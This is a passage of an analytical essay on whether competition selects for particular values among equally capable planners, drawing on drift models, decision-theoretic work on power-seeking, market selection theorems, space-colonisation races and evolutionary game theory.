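In the investment example nobody dies, so shares stay constant. If agents die and others replace them, shares change even when all values are equally fit. Suppose a region has room for exactly *N* agents. Every so often, a randomly chosen agent copies itself, and the copy replaces another randomly chosen agent. The agents resemble bacteria and other haploid organisms, which carry a single set of genes and pass all of it on.

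Now one agent acquires a new value that doesn't affect how often it copies itself. Over time, lines of descent die out until every living agent descends from just one of the *N* agents alive today. No agent has an advantage, so each is equally likely to be that ancestor, and the new value eventually takes over the region with probability 1/*N*.

By the same reasoning, if 30 out of 100 agents love art, art lovers have a 30 per cent chance of taking over. A common value is more likely to take over than a rare one, even though it is no better at spreading. In a population of *N* agents, a neutral value that starts with one agent and does take over needs on the order of *N* generations, so the process is slow in a large population.

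Suppose instead that the new value gives an agent a small advantage *s*, so that it is 1 + *s* times as likely as any other agent to be the next to copy itself. The number of agents with the new value then goes up and down like the chips of a gambler who starts with one chip and wins 1 + *s* times as often as he loses. He plays until he has *N* chips or none. His chance of reaching *N* is

*P* = (1 − 1/(1 + *s*)) / (1 − 1/(1 + *s*)^*N*).

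For small *s* this is close to *s*/(1 − e^(−*Ns*)), so the outcome depends on the product *Ns*. If *Ns* is far below 1, the denominator is about *Ns* and the chance is about 1/*N*, the same as with no advantage. If *Ns* is far above 1, the denominator is about 1 and the chance is about *s*.

| Agents (*N*) | Advantage (*s*) | *N* × *s* | Chance of taking over | Chance if neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
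| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1005% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1% | −10 | 0.00004% | 0.1% |

A one per cent advantage hardly matters among ten agents, but among a thousand it makes a value about ten times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage. A one per cent handicap in the larger group makes a takeover almost impossible. Even a favoured value usually dies out early, while only a few agents hold it. Small advantages compound steadily only once a value is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it.

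So values can be neutral in one population and not in another. If a few enormous agents divided up the future, chance could easily outweigh modest differences in fitness. Among a trillion settlers, an advantage of one part in a billion would be enough for selection to matter. Christiano's argument therefore covers a crowded future only if the agents' plans match very closely.

### How often different goals share a plan

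In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test how far agents with different goals would choose the same means. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy her, and treats these numbers as random. We expect no world to please her more than any other, she is as likely to like a world a given amount more than average as the same amount less, and we learn nothing about her view of one world from her view of another. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

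Gallow proves that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Suppose she can mine an asteroid or leave it alone. For every set of desires that favours mining, there is an equally likely set, with all her likes and dislikes reversed, that favours leaving it alone. When she has *n* acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being her best choice, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. We therefore can't rule out that she will pass up resources.

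Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most people sensibly don't spend their lives trying to become billionaires. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Christiano's argument needs the stronger claim, that resources are worth pursuing, because an agent that would merely benefit from resources does not grow any faster.

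However, random desires make some kinds of choice more likely. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, and she tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Gallow illustrates the last tendency with a game in which Sia can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes, and she is equally likely to want any of them most. She has an even chance of preferring the first prize to any particular other prize, but only a one in ten chance of preferring it to all nine others, so she waits with 90 per cent probability.

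An agent that tends to keep its choices open can still risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger than with taking the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to pull it.

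A reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, replied that these examples leave out what makes resources useful. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps, in which an agent can make small changes directly or first build technology that lets it make larger ones. The reader argued that most agents with random goals about that world's whole history would build the technology early. Gallow answered that any two complete plans would still be equally likely to be the better one. More plans might begin with technology, but their results might also be harder to predict, and Gallow did not know which effect would be larger.

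The game with ten prizes shows that both could be right. Any two complete plans, such as "take the first prize" and "wait for the seventh", are equally likely to be the better one, yet nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. If resources open up enough futures, gathering them could be the best first step for most goals even though no single plan stands out. The reader's model makes this plausible when the future is long, but the reader did not prove it.

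In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a more favourable result for cases where one position clearly gives an agent more power than another. Tarsney measures a position's power by the range of probabilities it lets the agent give to different outcomes. If the first position offers everything the second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

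Few real choices are so clear-cut, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to a quarter, leaving each of the others at a twelfth. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one will choose the first position, where it is certain to succeed, over the second, where its chance is eleven in twelve. An agent that wants just one outcome will choose the second, where its chance is a quarter rather than a ninth, so neither position is more powerful for every goal.

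Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to how agents will behave where many powers compete, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other valuable things. It is a better guide to the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. This limits how much the result supports Christiano's argument, which is about competing agents.

Still, Gallow's randomly chosen agent differs from the planners Christiano had in mind. The milk deliverer cares about the next half hour, whereas Christiano's planners care about what they can bring about much later. In a race for resources, the milk deliverer would soon own only a tiny share, as would any other agent whose goals gave it no reason to expand. Selection would act strongly against such goals at first, but might then have little effect on the differences between the goals that remained.

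A long horizon does not make every goal favour expansion. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gives the example of agents who object to causing "space pollution". They may care about the next billion years and still expand more slowly than their neighbours, because they dislike expansion itself. Christiano's conclusion is more plausible for goals that concern only how an agent eventually uses its resources than for goals that restrict how it may get them.

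### Fanatics, caution and short-sighted power

Christiano used the argument to support optimism about the future. Crawford divides Christiano's case into three premises and doubts all of them. The premises are that the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values will be fairly close to Christiano's, and that a future shaped by such people will be good by Christiano's standards. The third premise is about whether well-meaning people would succeed, for example in giving powerful AI the values they intended, and has little to do with selection.

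Crawford objects to the second premise on the grounds that fanatics also care about the future. In one of Crawford's simulations, people with a long view and values like Christiano's begin as 1 per cent of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics begin as 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and the rest are short-sighted people with a rate of 1. The first group rises to just over 20 per cent, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. If these rates continued, it would be back to about 1 per cent by period 20.

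The result follows from growth rates that Crawford chose for illustration. Crawford admits that a fanatical group probably wouldn't keep such an advantage forever, but thinks it just as unlikely that benevolent people would always outgrow every fanatical one. The historical examples are movements such as Nazism and Maoism, which recruited quickly in times of fear and upheaval. They show that some values spread well among humans, who often adopt beliefs for reasons other than careful planning, but they are weaker evidence about agents that all plan equally well.

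Even neutral selection would not justify Christiano's optimism. If the two far-sighted groups grew equally fast, they would keep whatever shares they started with, even if the fanatics had started as the majority. The benevolent group would stay five times as large as the fanatics only because it started five times as large.

A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Crawford treats it as the number of members multiplied by the average member's influence. Benevolent people might have more influence each because they reason well and are willing to cooperate, or fanatics might have more because they are readier to seize power and silence opponents.

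Crawford objects to the first premise on the grounds that caring about the long run can make people cautious. Benevolent people with a long view know how much is at stake and how badly they could misjudge the effects of drastic action. They may also doubt that they would keep their present values after more thought. So they may hesitate to take an irreversible step that someone more certain, or less concerned about the future, would take at once. This challenges the assumption of equal plans, since two agents could be equally patient and clever and still differ in how much they fear making a mistake. How far caution sets an agent back depends on the available opportunities. A cautious agent can invest at 2 per cent as easily as a reckless one, but it will fall behind if the fastest ways to grow are also the most dangerous.

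Short-sighted people can also change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have consequences long after anyone involved has died. This is a good objection to the claim that far-sighted people will have the most influence over the future, but a weaker one to the claim that selection favours them, because a decision can affect the climate for centuries without making short-sightedness more common.

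## Which values still spread faster among planners

Christiano argued that selection would not favour some good planners over others because of their values, except for patience. This is a large exception because patience is part of what an agent wants, not a measure of how well it reasons. A perfect planner can also grow slowly because it wants things that use up resources along the way, or because it objects to the fastest means of growing.

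### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists have studied the effect of patience most closely in markets, where agents gain and lose wealth by trading and do not reproduce. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces this research to economists of the 1950s such as Milton Friedman, who argued that firms that fail to maximise profits eventually run out of money. Others similarly expected investors who forecast badly to lose their wealth to those who forecast well.

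*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved a version of this claim for agents who choose how much to save. Among agents with the same *discount factor*, those who predict accurately prosper most, and the market drives out the rest. The discount factor, β, is the weight an agent gives to a benefit one period away relative to the same benefit now. A benefit 100 periods away has about 37 per cent of its present weight for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.6 per cent for one with a discount factor of 0.95.

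In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley explain a more general result they published in 2006. In their model, a fixed number of traders live forever and share one good, whose total supply can vary only within certain limits. In each period, chance selects one of several states of the world, such as rain or drought. Markets are *complete*, meaning that for every possible state, traders can buy a claim that pays out only in that state. Traders can differ in their discount factors, their beliefs about how likely each state is, and their utility functions, which also determine how they feel about risk.

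Suppose traders *i* and *j* consume amounts *c*i and *c*j in period *t*. Then

*u*′i(*c*i) / *u*′j(*c*j) = *k* × (βj/βi)^*t* × (*P*j/*P*i).

Here *u*′ is marginal utility, the value to a trader of consuming slightly more, and *k* is a constant that depends on the traders' initial wealth. *P* is the probability that a trader assigned in advance to the whole sequence of states that occurred. If the two sides were unequal, both traders could gain by exchanging consumption in one period or state for consumption in another, and complete markets let them do so.

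The formula becomes simple when both traders have the same beliefs and their utility is the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility is then 1/*c*, so *c*i/*c*j changes by a factor of βi/βj each period. If one trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.99, the impatient trader's relative consumption after 100 periods is

(0.95/0.99)^100 ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 per cent of its starting level.

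The difference comes from saving. A trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invests the rest, so the impatient trader consumes 5 per cent and the patient one 1 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, the impatient trader consumes five times as much at first and continues to consume more until about period 40. It gets the early consumption it wanted, so it has made no mistake, but its share of the wealth still shrinks towards zero.

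False beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility and equal wealth bet on a fair coin. They divide their savings between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, so the one who knows the coin is fair bets half on heads, and the one who thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance bets 60 per cent on it. Each head multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth, relative to the other's, by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mistaken trader has about 13 per cent of the accurate trader's wealth.

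Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*. If state *s* has true probability *p*s and a trader believes that its probability is *q*s, the trader's index is

log β − Σ *p*s log(*p*s/*q*s), summed over all states *s*.

The second term measures the error in the trader's beliefs, and is zero if they are correct. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption almost surely tends to zero. In the coin example, the false belief lowers the index by about 0.02, roughly as much as a 2 per cent lower discount factor would. A trader with false beliefs can therefore drive out an accurate one if it is sufficiently more patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistaken trader will drive out an accurate trader with 0.96, but will lose to one with 0.98.

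Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index, even though a cautious art lover and a bold copy maker would accept different gambles. If the copy maker has the higher index, the ratio of the art lover's marginal utility to the copy maker's grows without limit. The copy maker's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because its consumption can't exceed the limited total supply. The art lover's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if its consumption shrinks to nothing. The shape of the utility functions affects how fast it shrinks. If marginal utility were 1/*c*² for both traders in the earlier example, the impatient trader's relative consumption would still be about 13 per cent of its starting level after 100 periods.

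This result supports part of Christiano's argument. The formula does not include what traders do with the good they consume, so a patient trader who buys art survives as well as an equally patient one who buys yachts. But this follows from the model's assumption that consumption produces no further wealth. If a copy maker's copies work and earn money, its spending on them is partly an investment, which the model leaves out. Blume and Easley also stress that their models are economic, not biological, with no counterpart to the inheritance of genes.

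Equal indices do not always keep shares steady. Suppose one trader thinks a fair coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and another thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. They are equally wrong, so their indices are equal if they are equally patient. Each head multiplies the first trader's relative wealth by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If heads get 20 ahead, the first trader's relative wealth is more than 3,000 times what it was at the start, but a long enough run of tails will reverse this. Each trader will hold nearly all the wealth again and again, but never permanently. This resembles random drift, except that the traders' mistaken bets produce the swings.

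### Growing economies and missing markets

Attitudes to risk are irrelevant only when total supply is limited. Settlers who spread through empty space have no such limit for a long time, and Blume and Easley show that the shape of utility then matters. Suppose marginal utility is 1/*c*^γ, so that extra consumption loses value faster with wealth when γ is higher. If total supply grows by a factor of e^*g* each period, the survival index changes by −(γ − 1)*g*. With growth of 2 per cent, an agent with γ = 2 can keep up with an agent with γ = 1 only if its discount factor is about 2 per cent higher, such as 0.989 against 0.97.

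An agent with a high γ saves less now because it expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will matter less to it. This would happen even if the agents faced no risk. An art lover who cares much less about its thousandth gallery than its first would grow more slowly than an equally patient copy maker who values every copy equally. This effect did not arise when the settlers cared only about period 500, because they had no earlier consumption to compare with later consumption.

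Markets may also be *incomplete*, meaning that traders can't buy a separate claim on every state. Blume and Easley constructed an example of such a market in which accuracy is a disadvantage. Two traders can save only by buying a single asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other expects the asset to triple their money. With the utility function and discount factor in the example, each trader saves a share of its wealth proportional to the return it expects. The accurate trader saves a quarter and the optimist three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start equally rich, the accurate trader owns less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

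The accurate trader would bet against the optimist's forecast, but no available asset allows that bet. With complete markets it could make the bet, and the optimist would vanish instead. The example also depends on the utility function. A trader with logarithmic utility saves the same share whatever return it expects, so optimism would not make it save more. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's observation that accurate traders with logarithmic utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets.

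Later work found further exceptions. Coury and a co-author showed that in incomplete markets a range of beliefs can survive whatever the traders' discount factors, including some beliefs that never approach the truth. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) studied markets in which some agents can trade fewer assets than others. In these markets, all the agents survive if they are equally patient, have correct beliefs, and face nested restrictions, meaning that for any two agents, one can distinguish between all the states that the other can. Massari found that attitudes to risk can affect survival when there are infinitely many traders, and that accurate traders sometimes lose.

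Settlers several light years apart would struggle to insure one another against a failed harvest or a broken engine, so their situation would probably be closer to an incomplete market. Patience would still help, because agents that save more grow faster when returns are equal. But the theorems give less reason to expect that accurate beliefs will always win, or that attitudes to risk won't matter.

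### Paying for what one values along the way

An agent can be perfectly patient and still spend as it goes. An art lover may want every generation of its settlers to have music, for example, and not think that a concert in period 500 makes up for silence in period 3. Suppose such an art lover spends 1 per cent of its resources on art each period, and a copy maker with the same returns reinvests everything. After 500 periods, the art lover's size relative to the copy maker's is

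0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7 per cent, if they started out equal. The rate of return makes no difference to this figure.

The art lover may still be thriving. At a return of 2 per cent per period, it has grown about 130-fold, while the copy maker has grown about 20,000-fold. Its falling share harms its art only if the copy maker uses its greater size to take territory or raise prices. That seems likely in a crowded region, but the art lover may hardly notice the copy maker's growth in an empty one. If art used up only 0.1 per cent of the art lover's resources per period, the same fall in share would take 5,000 periods, so even a hobby that uses few resources could become rare if the contest lasted long enough.

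In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes one scenario in which competition favours agents that work all the time, and activities such as play, humour and friendship disappear because they take time away from production. Agents might meanwhile become more complex and capable, so a distant observer could mistake the change for progress. Bostrom fears "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about".

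But an activity that uses resources does not necessarily put an agent at a disadvantage. Singing takes time, but it may also attract mates or help a group work together. Bostrom suggests that displays requiring a lot of resources could have evolved because they were hard to fake, and so showed a person's quality to others. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) gives this possibility more weight. It argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they came from the same harsh competition for limited resources that shaped every other species. If competition once produced love and curiosity, further competition may not select against them.

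The argument shows that such values can survive some kinds of competition, but not that they will survive every kind. Bostrom points out that agents could find other ways to prove their quality, such as letting someone inspect their minds directly, and then singing might only waste time. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares this danger to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that evolved in a laboratory. The biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to copy itself, and shorter strands that had lost most of their genes outcompeted the original. The lost genes had been useful when the virus had to infect bacteria, but in the test tube they only slowed copying. Technology that removes old constraints on human life could similarly tempt people to give up traits that those constraints had made useful.

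*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses an even more extreme possibility, raised by Bostrom, involving minds that run on computers. Users could copy such minds and modify them for particular jobs, and the minds could lose whatever did not help with the work, as whales lost their feet. If conscious experience turned out to be useless in economic competition, it too might disappear, but nobody knows whether a mind could do the same work as efficiently without being conscious.

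### Means that some agents refuse to use

The art lover gives up growth to spend on music, and other agents may give it up to avoid causing harm. Buhler, who wrote *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues in a later essay that concern about suffering would be a particular handicap in a race to settle space.

Buhler compares two groups that value pleasure. The first gives no weight to suffering, while the second also wants to prevent suffering and expects fast expansion to cause some. Buhler defines a group's "disvalue penalty" as the suffering it expects to cause for each unit of value it creates if it expands as fast as it can. The first group's penalty is always zero.

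A made-up example shows how this could slow the second group down. Suppose unrestrained expansion would create 10 units of value and 3 of suffering, for a net gain of 7. Careful expansion would reduce the suffering to 1 unit for every 10 units of value, but would leave the group with a fraction *f* less territory, so its net gain would be 9(1 − *f*). This is more than 7 as long as *f* is below about 22 per cent, so the group would give up as much as a fifth of its territory to be careful. The group that ignores suffering would give up none, and both choices are rational given each group's values.

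Buhler thinks that a group that wants to reduce suffering can't leave much of that work until after it has expanded. It may need to prepare to avoid a terrible conflict before it meets a rival. The programs that help it expand may themselves suffer during the expansion. It also has more reason to spend time on precautions early, because if its values change by accident or an enemy alters them, it may cause the suffering it most wanted to prevent. People today who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, but this may not be true of planners in general.

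The careful group could also join the faster one and argue for caution from inside. Buhler expects members who push hard for caution to lose influence because they slow the project down, while those who keep quiet remain. This seems plausible for a company in a hurry, but it assumes that caution rarely prevents disasters that would slow the group down even more. Buhler is deeply uncertain about how much the effect matters and doesn't estimate how much caution slows a project.

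*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* also separates competition within a civilisation from competition between civilisations. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to matter much more, unless an early *lock-in* prevents it. In a lock-in, some agent or institution fixes values for a very long time and halts competition over them. One civilisation can contain many colonies with different values, and colonies at the front of an expansion might come to value whatever keeps them there. One reader thought both effects were weak, because strong selection requires many different agents competing over a long time. The reader added that the people now seeking control of advanced AI seem more interested in expansion than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the race to settle space has hardly begun, so we should not expect to see its effects yet.

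Another reader compared the best possible technology to a mountaintop. If many routes lead there, a group that refuses one can take another and lose little, as when a banned fuel has an equally good substitute. If the only route requires something the group refuses to do, such as creating programs that suffer, the group will never get there, and rivals that do it may dominate the group. So how strongly selection acts against a scruple depends partly on whether a group can keep the scruple and still reach the technology.

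### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that planners who value something other than expansion would spread only slightly more slowly than those who value nothing else. In his example, two civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can travel almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

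Both civilisations would probably send out self-replicating probes. Every probe needs engines, fuel, shielding, tools for building more probes, and a computer with extensive information about navigation and technology. A Eudaimonian probe also needs instructions to create happy lives later. Shulman estimates that those instructions might increase the stored information by one part in a billion. Storage could be a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow its journey by only one part in a trillion.

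By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind. Differences in the spacing of stars, or collisions with dust and rocks, would matter far more. The figures are rough guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but even if Shulman's estimate of the gap were a million times too small, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind.

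Even this small a handicap would be decisive if the civilisations could expand forever. After a trillion trillion light years, that one part in a trillion would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them and take nearly everything beyond. But because our universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years. Selection between the two civilisations must stop when they run out of galaxies, before the gap grows large enough to matter.

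Shulman's argument is strongest for values that an agent can wait to act on until colonisation is finished. The Eudaimonians only need to carry instructions and follow them later. They don't mind what the probes do on the way, so Buhler's objections mostly don't apply to them. A civilisation that cared about suffering among the probes themselves could not wait until it reached the last galaxy to act on that concern. Shulman's figures don't show how much acting on it earlier would hinder its expansion.

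The race could also waste much of what the two sides are competing for. Shulman imagines Locusts dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with almost no chance of reaching the front. The Eudaimonians would burn resources in the same way at first, if it won them enough territory to be worthwhile. But they would stop as the universe filled up, since using the last star systems as fuel would gain them nothing. A race can therefore leave the two sides with equal shares but fewer resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has also asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones, considers such waste a less serious threat than good values losing their share of the future.

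Hanson agreed with Shulman that patient settlers could keep a large share if they first competed as hard as everyone else. They would have to devote each star system's resources to the race until the system was too far behind the front to make a difference. Hanson added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This reply is fair if the programmers know how to do it and the program stays the same over billions of years. Shulman expects digital error correction to help keep the program unchanged.

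### Deferral without end

The Eudaimonians know to stop expanding when they run out of galaxies. Without such an endpoint, agents that plan to use their resources later might never use them, because waiting one more period always leaves them with more.

Suppose an art lover values every unit of art equally, and its investments grow by 2 per cent per period forever. If its discount factor is above 1/1.02, or about 0.98, it will always wait and never spend anything on art. It could avoid this by becoming less patient, but with a discount factor below that threshold it would spend everything at once and fall behind its rivals.

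Agents with logarithmic utility avoid both extremes because they spend a constant fraction of their wealth. They get some art in every period, but fall behind any rival that spends a smaller fraction. An art lover could instead choose a date in advance and spend everything then. This works if its rivals can't attack it, although any date will look too early in hindsight. If rivals can attack, the first agent to stop growing may lose its galleries to one that is still growing.

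A sensible art lover would notice that if it kept waiting, it would never make any art. It might then start making art and accept a shrinking share of the population. Its plan would no longer match the copy maker's, so selection would no longer be neutral between their values. Or it might keep waiting and remain as numerous as the copy maker, still loving art but never acting on it. The copy maker does not face this choice, because every step of its expansion gives it more of what it wants.

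The art lover can safely devote resources to art only once the competition for territory ends, and that competition can continue after all the territory is claimed if owners can still take it from one another. A reader of Shulman's argument objected that settlers who can't defend a star system might have to put everything they own into weapons just to survive. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are large, and that an owner who feared an attack could at least use up its resources quickly on what it valued. Using them up quickly would work for an owner who wanted art that takes a century to make, but not for one who wanted to keep a civilisation happy for a trillion years.

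Assadi describes three conditions that could stop such competition. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to enforce a ban together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its rivals. Without any of these, Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

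Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Most of them would probably not have chosen this, but they had no way to agree with everyone else to prevent it.

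The freedom people now have to spend on what they value may not last. Most people in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, and Assadi points out that countries keep many customs that seem to disadvantage them. But wealth can't grow forever if fixed resources can yield only so much, and a growing population could then use up the surplus. Rapid technological change may also be protecting such customs for now, because what gives an advantage in one century may not do so in the next. If technology stopped changing, selection would have much longer to act on the same differences.

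Agents that reached a safe end to the contest would probably agree less than before. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people with different moral views now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for many purposes. Once people have as much of these goods as they can use, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their plans will diverge. The art lover and the copy maker could then build different worlds, and the difference would no longer affect how fast either grew.

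## What changes when others can see an agent's values

A group of settlers with a region to itself grows at a rate that depends on its own choices, such as how much it saves and which methods it refuses to use. Once it has neighbours, its growth also depends on how they treat it, which may depend on what they think it wants. They may give way to a group they know to be vengeful and push hard against one they know to be mild, so two groups that plan equally well could still grow at different rates.

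Economists study such effects with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Older evolutionary game theory assumes that individuals inherit a fixed way of acting. In the indirect approach, they inherit preferences and choose the actions that best satisfy them. Their actions determine their *material payoffs*, which stand for fitness, so preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

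Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, explain that models of preference evolution usually assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences. For any mix of preferences, behaviour first settles into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody would get more of what they want by changing only their own action. Selection then slowly changes the mix. A preference is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone has it, any rare newcomer with a different preference earns less. In Güth and Yaari's original example, the players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was stable.

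### A fight over four units

Suppose two agents meet over a resource worth 4 units of material payoff. Each can fight or yield, and they choose at the same time. One agent's payoffs are:

| | Other agent fights | Other agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fights | −1 | 4 |
| Agent yields | 0 | 2 |

Suppose both agents are *payoff-maximisers*, which want as many units as they can get. The art lover and the copy maker are both payoff-maximisers while they are gathering resources. If the other agent fights with probability *p*, an agent earns −*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 5*p* on average by fighting and 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p* by yielding. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent fights two thirds of the time and earns 2/3 of a unit on average.

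If one agent enjoys fighting, and the pleasure is worth more than one unit to it, it would rather fight than yield whatever the other agent does. The pleasure adds nothing to its fitness, but it changes how others act. A payoff-maximiser that knows it is facing a fighter expects −1 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it yields and the fighter takes all 4 units.

A payoff-maximiser could also threaten to fight, but a rival that knew its values would ignore the threat. The rival would know that the payoff-maximiser would calculate that yielding was better than a fight that was otherwise certain. Perfect calculation doesn't help here, because yielding is the payoff-maximiser's best choice at that point. The payoff-maximiser is at a disadvantage because others can predict that it will yield.

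Fighters do badly against each other, so they can't take over completely. If they make up a share *x* of the population and agents meet at random, a fighter earns 4(1 − *x*) − *x* on average, and a payoff-maximiser earns (2/3)(1 − *x*). Fighters spread as long as they earn more, which they do until

4 − 5*x* = (2/3)(1 − *x*), or *x* = 10/13.

At that point, selection has raised the share of agents with the fighters' value to about 77 per cent, and both types earn only 2/13 of a unit, compared with the 2/3 that agents earned before the fighters arrived.

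The result holds even if payoff-maximisers handle their own disputes well. If they tossed a coin to decide who fights and who yields, they would each earn 2 units on average. Fighters would still invade and level off at two thirds of the population.

### When values are hidden

The fighters' advantage disappears if nobody can recognise them. Suppose payoff-maximisers know what share of the population are fighters, but not whether they are facing one. While fighters are below two thirds of the population, payoff-maximisers fight just often enough to keep the probability that a random opponent fights at 2/3. If half the population are fighters, payoff-maximisers fight a third of the time. Fighting and yielding then have the same expected payoff, 2/3 of a unit, so selection favours neither type. If chance pushes fighters above two thirds, payoff-maximisers always yield and earn more than fighters,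 so the fighters' share falls back.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews a more general result: in a large population where agents meet at random and preferences are private, a preference for maximising one's own fitness is stable under mild mathematical conditions. It resists every newcomer except *behavioural alikes*, whose preferences can lead them to act as a fitness-maximiser might. The fighter is a behavioural alike because a payoff-maximiser facing a 2/3 chance of a fight is equally willing to fight or yield.

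This exception covers planners such as a patient art lover that wants resources for future galleries. Such an agent acts as a fitness-maximiser would, so the theorem gives no reason to expect selection to remove its love of art. When values are hidden, the theorem is therefore consistent with the idea that good planning can make different values selectively neutral.

The theorem fails in many games when the population is small, because even one newcomer then changes how everyone else should behave. It also fails when agents tend to meet their own kind, as settlers surrounded by their own descendants would. Let *r* be the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. Alger reports that selection then favours a type called *Homo moralis*, which maximises

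(1 − *r*) × (its actual payoff) + *r* × (its payoff if its partner acted as it does).

In the fighting game, a population of this type fights with probability (2/3)(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 1/2, each agent fights only two ninths of the time and earns about 1.85 units. Agents can therefore behave fairly peacefully even when their values are hidden, provided that a peaceful agent's gains go mostly to others like it.

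### Spite, generosity and secret handshakes

Visible values do not always favour aggression. Alger gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first one's fitness is

*w*(*x*, *y*) = (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*².

The more one agent fishes, the less the other gains from fishing. Two fitness-maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and subtracts half of the other's fitness from its own when deciding what to do, it raises its effort to about 4.52. The other anticipates this and cuts back to about 3.87, which leaves more fish for the spiteful one.

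The spiteful person's fitness is about 16.02, slightly above the original 16, and the other's is about 14.98. That small advantage is enough for spite to spread while it is rare. Two spiteful people who meet get only about 14.8 each, so this much spite levels off at about 13 per cent of the population. Among preferences that add or subtract some multiple of the other's fitness, the stable one in this game subtracts a fifth of it. If everyone has that preference, each person's fitness is about 15.6, still below the original 16.

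When one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in much teamwork, the effect reverses. A partner who knows that someone is generous expects them to work hard, and so works harder too. If the minus sign in the formula for *w* becomes a plus, the stable preference is for one's own fitness plus a third of the partner's. Alger and Weibull proved the general pattern and conclude that pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games when preferences are known.

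These results depend on which preferences the modeller allows. The fighting game had only two types, fighters and payoff-maximisers. Suppose a third type treats both as fighters do, but its members recognise each other and yield. They would do as well as fighters against everyone else, and would earn 2 units instead of −1 when they met each other. They would displace first the fighters and eventually the payoff-maximisers, leaving everyone earning 2 units.

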